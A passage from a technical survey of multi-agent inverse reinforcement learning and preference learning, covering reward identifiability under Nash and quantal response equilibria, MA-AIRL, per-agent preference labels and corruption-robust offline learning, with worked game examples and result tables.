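| True reward | 95.2 | 75.2 | 53.4 | 84.3 |
| Learned reward model | 23.9 | 46.5 | 7.2 | 37.5 |

With the true reward, this method beat group sampling on all four tasks. With a learned reward, it did far worse than group sampling, and on three tasks it did worse than no training. The critic adds its own errors to those of the reward model, which also changes from round to round. Hejna and Sadigh wanted to avoid this buildup of errors by removing the reward model, but group sampling avoids much of it by removing the critic instead.

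Stronger comparators helped in some cases and hurt in others. When a model four times the agents' size wrote the competing answers, the writing score fell from 86.3 to 66.5 with a reward model and from 92.9 to 71.8 with DPO. Liu and colleagues suggest that small agents may be unable to reproduce what makes the larger model's answers better. Letting the comparator see both agents' information while the agents still worked separately did even more harm in coding, where the pass rate fell to about 20 per cent with a reward model and 17 per cent with DPO. But using DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model from another family, as the comparator raised DPO's results on every task except writing. In coding, for example, the pass rate rose from 58.8 to 65.7 per cent.

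Nearly all of these tests used two agents. Adding a third in travel planning raised the reward-model approach's score slightly, from 70.5 to 72.6 per cent. In tool use, a third agent helped before training but not after, and the reward-model approach's score fell from 22.7 to 18.4. Liu and colleagues say it fell because the reward model has to learn to score longer joint answers from the same number of labels, and because with three agents it is harder to work out which one was responsible for the result.

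## What can be recovered when agents have different rewards?

Two delivery companies that use the same roads have different rewards, as do a striker and a goalkeeper. The usual model for such cases is a Markov game. It has states, joint actions and transition probabilities like the cooperative model, but each agent i has its own reward rᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ), which can depend on every agent's action.

In a game, an agent's best policy depends on the other agents' policies, so game theorists look for an equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can raise its expected reward by changing only its own policy.

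### One equilibrium among several

*On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) uses a version of the stag hunt as its main example. Two hunters each choose to hunt stag or hare. Each earns 3 if both choose stag, 1 if both choose hare, and nothing if they choose differently. Hunting stag together and hunting hare together are both Nash equilibria.

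Suppose an observer only ever sees both hunters hunt stag. She can conclude that neither would gain by switching alone, but she learns nothing about either hunter's rewards when the other hunts hare. Freihaut and Ramponi give two other games that fit her observations equally well. The table shows hunter 1's reward in each game, and hunter 2's is the mirror image.

| Hunter 1, hunter 2 | Original | First alternative | Second alternative |
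|---|---|---|---|
| Stag, stag | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Stag, hare | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Hare, stag | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Hare, hare | 1 | −1 | −10 |

In the first alternative, stag is the better choice whatever the other hunter does, so hunting hare together is no longer an equilibrium. The second adds equilibria in which one hunter hunts stag and the other hare. A reward that fits the data can therefore turn a coordination game into a different kind of game.

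Freihaut and Ramponi consider accepting only rewards that explain every equilibrium of the original game. But the observer usually sees just one, and computing even one Nash equilibrium is intractable in general.

### Soft policies in a game

In a quantal response equilibrium, each agent plays a softmax policy against the policies of the others:

πᵢ(aᵢ|s) ∝ exp( Q̄ᵢ(s,aᵢ)/β ),

where Q̄ᵢ(s,aᵢ) is the average of agent i's soft Q-function over the other agents' actions. Every action now has some probability, so the observer can also learn from how often each hunter chooses hare.

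Entropy regularisation makes the equilibrium unique in two-player zero-sum games, but not in games in general. Freihaut and Ramponi claim uniqueness without this restriction. With β = 0.25, their stag hunt has three quantal response equilibria, in which each hunter chooses stag about 3 per cent, 13 per cent or over 99.99 per cent of the time. With β = 1 it has only one, at 94 per cent (a calculation not in the paper).

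The softmax formula holds in each of the several equilibria, but pooling data across them is risky. Suppose half the recordings at β = 0.25 come from pairs in the highest equilibrium and half from pairs in the lowest. On average each hunter chooses stag 51 per cent of the time, so an analyst who treats the recordings as one equilibrium infers that stag is better than hare by about 0.01. Against a partner who really chose stag 51 per cent of the time, stag would be better by 1.06.

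### What one agent's policy reveals

From agent i's side, the other agents are part of the environment as long as their policies stay fixed. Let r̄ᵢ(s,aᵢ) be agent i's reward for action aᵢ, averaged over what the others do in state s. Averaging the soft Bellman equation in the same way and solving for the reward gives

r̄ᵢ(s,aᵢ) = Q̄ᵢ(s,aᵢ) − γ E[Vᵢ(s′)], where Vᵢ(s) = β log Σ exp( Q̄ᵢ(s,aᵢ)/β ).

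The expectation is over the other agents' actions and the random transitions. This is the ordinary inverse soft Bellman operator, applied to the decision process that agent i faces. Freihaut and Ramponi point out that the single-agent results of Cao and colleagues therefore apply only to the averaged reward r̄ᵢ.

The operator would recover agent i's full reward, as Qᵢ(s,a) − γE[Vᵢ(s′)], if it were given every agent's policy and Qᵢ for every joint action. But agent i's behaviour depends only on the average Q̄ᵢ, so it doesn't reveal Qᵢ for each joint action.

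Suppose two agents have three actions each. In every state, agent 1's reward has nine entries, one for each joint action. Averaging over agent 2's actions reduces these to three numbers, one for each of agent 1's own actions. Agent 1's policy determines only two independent differences between those numbers, since its three probabilities sum to 1. Even in a one-step game, this leaves seven of the nine reward entries undetermined.

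Rock-paper-scissors shows that very different rewards can lead to the same play. (The examples with this game are not from the papers.) Let a win be worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. In the quantal response equilibrium, both players choose each action a third of the time. Every action then has an average reward of zero, so the same play would also result if every outcome were worth zero. The two rewards lead to different play if player 2 starts playing rock every time. With β = 1, player 1 would respond with paper 67 per cent of the time under the original rewards, but only 33 per cent of the time under zero rewards.

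Freihaut and Ramponi show that soft play can rule out both of the distorted stag hunts, but they assume that the hunters have the same rewards and known, different temperatures. With temperatures of 2 and 1, the hunters choose stag 78 and 89 per cent of the time. Let x be the gain from choosing stag over hare when the other hunter chooses stag, and y the gain from choosing hare over stag when the other chooses hare. The two policies give

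0.894x − 0.106y = 2.58 and 0.784x − 0.216y = 2.14,

so x is about 3 and y about 1, as in the original game. If the hunters could have different rewards, each would have its own x and y and only one equation to determine them. Hunter 1's policy would then also fit a game in which stag is better by 2.58 whatever hunter 2 does, which is the same kind of distortion as in the first alternative.

Watching the same agent against different opponents would help recover its rewards, for the same reason that a second environment helps with a single agent. In a one-step game where each agent has three actions, each new opponent gives a different average of agent 1's rewards over the opponent's actions. Three opponents with sufficiently different policies determine how agent 1's rewards differ between its own actions for each action of the opponent, which gives six of the nine numbers needed to specify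 its rewards (this derivation is not in the paper). The other three describe how much agent 1 likes each of the opponent's actions. They don't affect its choices in a single step, but they would matter if agent 1 could influence what the opponent does later.

Another way to close the gap is to assume that the reward is separable, meaning it is the sum of one term for each player's action. Freihaut and Ramponi find that in a zero-sum game, this assumption determines the terms for a player's own actions in a state up to a constant, once the values of the next states are known. But the assumption is strong, because in a one-step game with separable rewards, a player's best action is the same whatever the opponent does. This rules out both the stag hunt and rock-paper-scissors.

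### When the estimates contain errors

Real data give only estimates of the policies and transition probabilities. Freihaut and Ramponi bound the resulting distance between a feasible reward and its counterpart in the set computed from the estimates. The bound depends on the errors in the agent's own log-probabilities, in the transition probabilities and in the other agent's policy. It divides all three by the product of the true and estimated probabilities of the other agent's action. If the other agent takes an action 1 per cent of the time, the bound for the reward at that action multiplies the errors by about 10,000.

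The guarantee also requires more data when some actions are rare. The amount grows with the inverse fourth power of the smallest action probability, so halving that probability requires sixteen times as much data. The amount also grows with the number of joint actions, and therefore exponentially with the number of agents.

They judge a recovered reward by how much any agent could gain, under the true rewards, by deviating from the policies computed from it. This measure is sensible for the game in which the data were collected. In a new game, even a reward estimated without error can fail, as the zero reward does when the rock-paper-scissors opponent changes.

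### Zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, player 2's reward is minus player 1's, so both players' behaviour is evidence about a single reward function. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies this case, where the quantal response equilibrium is unique. In a one-step game where one player has m actions and the other has n, the two policies give m + n − 2 linear equations for the rewards. With three actions each, that is four equations for nine unknown rewards.

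Assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the joint action leaves only d unknown weights. Each equation compares the features of two actions, averaged over the opponent's policy. The weights are unique if and only if the matrix of these equations has rank d, which requires d to be at most m + n − 2.

Whether the condition holds depends on how the agents play. Suppose the reward in rock-paper-scissors has two unknown weights, one for an ordinary win and one for a bonus when a player wins with rock. If the bonus weight is zero, both players choose each action equally often and the matrix has rank 1. We can then infer from their play that there is no bonus, but we can't infer the weight on an ordinary win. If both weights are 1 and β is 1, the players choose rock 37% of the time, paper 39% and scissors 24%. The matrix then has rank 2, so we can recover both weights from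 their play.

For games with several steps, Liao and colleagues assume that the Q-function is also a weighted sum of known features. They combine the equations from all states at each step and require the combined system to have rank d at the step in question and every later one. This rules out any combination of features that depends only on the state, because it would cancel when comparing actions and make the rank too low. The assumptions therefore exclude the free function of the state that makes single-agent rewards ambiguous, and the behaviour provides no evidence for excluding it.

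When the rank is too low, their algorithm returns a set of rewards instead of choosing one:

1. Estimate both players' policies at each step by counting their actions in each state.
2. Keep all feature weights that satisfy the equations to within a threshold and are not too large.
3. Compute Q and V for each set of weights that remains.
4. Estimate the transitions by regression.
5. Compute each reward as Q − γE[V(s′)].

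In this setting, V is player 1's average Q-value plus player 1's entropy bonus minus player 2's entropy bonus. Limiting the size of the weights bounds the recovered rewards, but the set can still contain infinitely many of them.

Liao and colleagues measure accuracy by the largest distance from any reward in one set, true or estimated, to the nearest reward in the other set. With high probability this distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of recorded episodes. The guarantee requires players to visit every state with at least some minimum probability at each step. A second version fits a parametric model of the policies and needs accuracy only on average over the states that players visit.

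The experiments used simulated players who followed the equilibrium exactly, with a known temperature of 2. In a one-step game with two unknown weights, the errors in the weights and the reward shrank at close to the predicted rate. In another, the data did not determine the six weights, so the recovered rewards did not necessarily approach the true one, but the equilibrium they predicted did approach the true equilibrium.

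The table shows results for a six-step game with four states and five actions per player, averaged over 100 repetitions. The second column gives the distance between the recovered and true rewards. The third gives the sum over players of the total variation distance between each player's predicted and true policies.

| Sample size | Reward error | Error in predicted play |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.46 | 0.0071 |
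| 20,000 | 1.90 | 0.0051 |
| 50,000 | 1.56 | 0.0033 |
| 100,000 | 1.44 | 0.0024 |

Ten times as much data cut the error in predicted play by two thirds, but the reward error by only about 40 per cent. Liao and colleagues care most about the error in predicted play, because it shows whether the reward explains the observed strategies. The reward error matters more for predicting play in a changed game.

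### Responding to actions instead of policies

An earlier method, from Yu, Song and Ermon's *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), uses a different idea of equilibrium. They imagine agents taking turns to revise their actions, each drawing a new action from a softmax policy that takes the others' current actions as given. After many rounds, the probabilities of the joint actions converge to what they call a logistic stochastic best response equilibrium. The survey *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents this equilibrium as a way to explain imperfect demonstrations by agents with limited computing power.

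Agents in this equilibrium can coordinate, while those in a quantal response equilibrium act independently given the state. In the matching game, two agents earn 1 if they choose the same action. At β = 1 they match 73 per cent of the time in this equilibrium, as under the joint soft policy, but only half the time in the quantal response equilibrium. Coordination also makes behaviour more informative. If agent 1 responds to agent 2's actual action, an observer can estimate a separate policy for agent 1 for each action of agent 2. In a one-step game with three actions each, that gives six of the nine numbers in agent 1's reward instead of two. The calculations in this paragraph are not from the paper.

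The probability of a joint action in this equilibrium has no simple formula. Yu and colleagues therefore replace it with a pseudolikelihood, the product of each agent's action probability given the other agents' actions. They prove that maximising it leads to the right answer as the number of demonstrations grows. Their algorithm, MA-AIRL, approximates this with adversarial training. For each agent, a classifier learns to distinguish the expert's steps from the learner's, and its score has the form

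f = g + γh(s′) − h(s).

Here g estimates the reward, and h absorbs potential shaping. In the published algorithm, however, each learned policy depends only on the state, and g depends only on the state and the agent's own action. Because g can't represent how an agent's reward varies with its opponent's action, the algorithm loses the extra information in practice.

Yu and colleagues tested MA-AIRL on small simulated tasks, using 200 demonstrations of 50 steps each. When three agents had to reach three landmarks, it scored −47.5, against −43.2 for the experts and −52.8 for MA-GAIL, the multi-agent version of GAIL. In a competitive task where one agent tried to reach a target and an adversary tried to keep it away, the rewards MA-AIRL recovered had an average correlation of 0.69 with the true ones over whole trajectories, compared with 0.45 for MA-GAIL. As with IQ-Learn, totals can agree even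 when the rewards for single steps do not. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that many later methods build on MA-GAIL and MA-AIRL, including some that use attention or share parameters between agents.

### One label per agent

Comparisons can avoid the averaging problem. *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) assumes that each pair of trajectories has a separate label for every agent, and that each label follows the Bradley–Terry model with that agent's own reward. A comparison of two joint actions then gives information about two particular entries of the agent's reward table. In a one-step game, agent 1's labels would determine its whole table up to a constant, given enough comparisons of all nine joint actions, so recovery depends on which joint actions appear in the data.

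Zhang and colleagues note that, for a single agent, data that cover the best policy are enough to learn it, because the learner can assume that anything missing from the data is bad. They use two one-step zero-sum games to prove that the same isn't true of games. The table gives player 1's reward, which player 2 wants to minimize.

| Player 1, player 2 | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
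| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In game 1, both players should always choose 0, and in game 2 both should always choose 1. If the data contain only the first and last rows, they include the equilibrium of whichever game is being played, but the rewards in those rows are the same in both games. Every comparison is a tie, so no amount of such data is enough to tell which game is being played.

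A wrong guess can lead to a large Nash gap, which is the sum of what each player could gain by changing its policy alone. Let x and y be the probabilities with which the learner's policies for players 1 and 2 choose 0. The Nash gap is 0.5(2 − x − y) in game 1 and 0.5(x + y) in game 2. The two gaps add up to 1, so whatever policies the learner chooses, the gap is at least 0.5 in one or both games.

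The missing evidence is what a player would get by deviating from the equilibrium while the others keep to it. Zhang and colleagues prove that it is enough for the data to cover an equilibrium and every deviation from it by a single agent. In game 1, that means adding the two middle rows. If ten agents with ten actions each have an equilibrium without randomness, the equilibrium and its one-agent deviations make up only 91 of the 10 billion joint actions in each state. But a reward learned from such data is unreliable when two agents deviate together, so it may not predict play in another game.

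The algorithm used in the proof estimates each agent's reward, then chooses the policies with the smallest cautious estimate of the Nash gap. It is too slow to use in practice, so in their experiments Zhang and colleagues trained an explicit reward model and then a VDN team. They varied the mix of recordings but kept the total number constant. The table shows the team's score, where higher is better.

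| Recordings | Spread | Reference | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts only | −21.0 | −29.0 | 3.4 |
| Three quarters experts, one quarter random play | −21.0 | −18.8 | 35.3 |
| Half experts, one quarter teams with one weaker agent, one quarter random play | −21.0 | −18.8 | 221.8 |
| Equal parts of these three and teams of weaker agents | −21.2 | −18.9 | 238.9 |

Including teams with one weaker agent made a large difference in Overcooked, where two cooks share a kitchen, but none in Spread or Reference. In Spread, where agents cover landmarks, the mix of teams hardly mattered. In Reference, where each agent knows only the other's target, including some random play was enough.

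Zhang and colleagues take these results as support for their theory, but they don't test it on agents with conflicting aims. The training objective adds up the agents' learned rewards, so the agents work as a team. In a fourth task, Tag, predators chase prey, but only the predators learn, while the prey follow a fixed policy. The experiments are evidence that varied data help a reward model, and that deviations by a single agent can be especially useful.

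### Corrupted labels

When labels come from several people, whose interests may compete, someone may also have a reason to tamper with them. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who sees the whole dataset and can change a fraction ε of its entries in any way, including their trajectories. The method estimates each agent's reward with a form of logistic regression that tolerates corrupted entries. It then uses these rewards to compute optimistic and pessimistic values, and looks for the policies with the smallest estimated Nash gap.

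How much harm the attacker can do depends on coverage. If the data cover all directions of the feature space well, the bound on the Nash gap grows almost in proportion to ε. If they cover only an equilibrium and its one-agent deviations, it grows with √ε. Cutting ε from 4 per cent to 1 per cent reduces the part of the bound due to corruption to about a quarter in the first case but only to a half in the second. Collecting more comparisons shrinks another term in both bounds, but it does not reduce the part due to corruption if the attacker can still change the same fraction of them.

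Neither method is practical, because computing a Nash equilibrium is intractable in general. Nika and colleagues therefore also aim for a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a coordinator may draw the joint action at random and no agent can gain on average by deciding in advance to ignore the coordinator. This weaker goal allows a much faster algorithm that keeps the √ε dependence and still needs only an equilibrium and its one-agent deviations in the data. However, the resulting policies may require a shared signal, which competing agents might not have.
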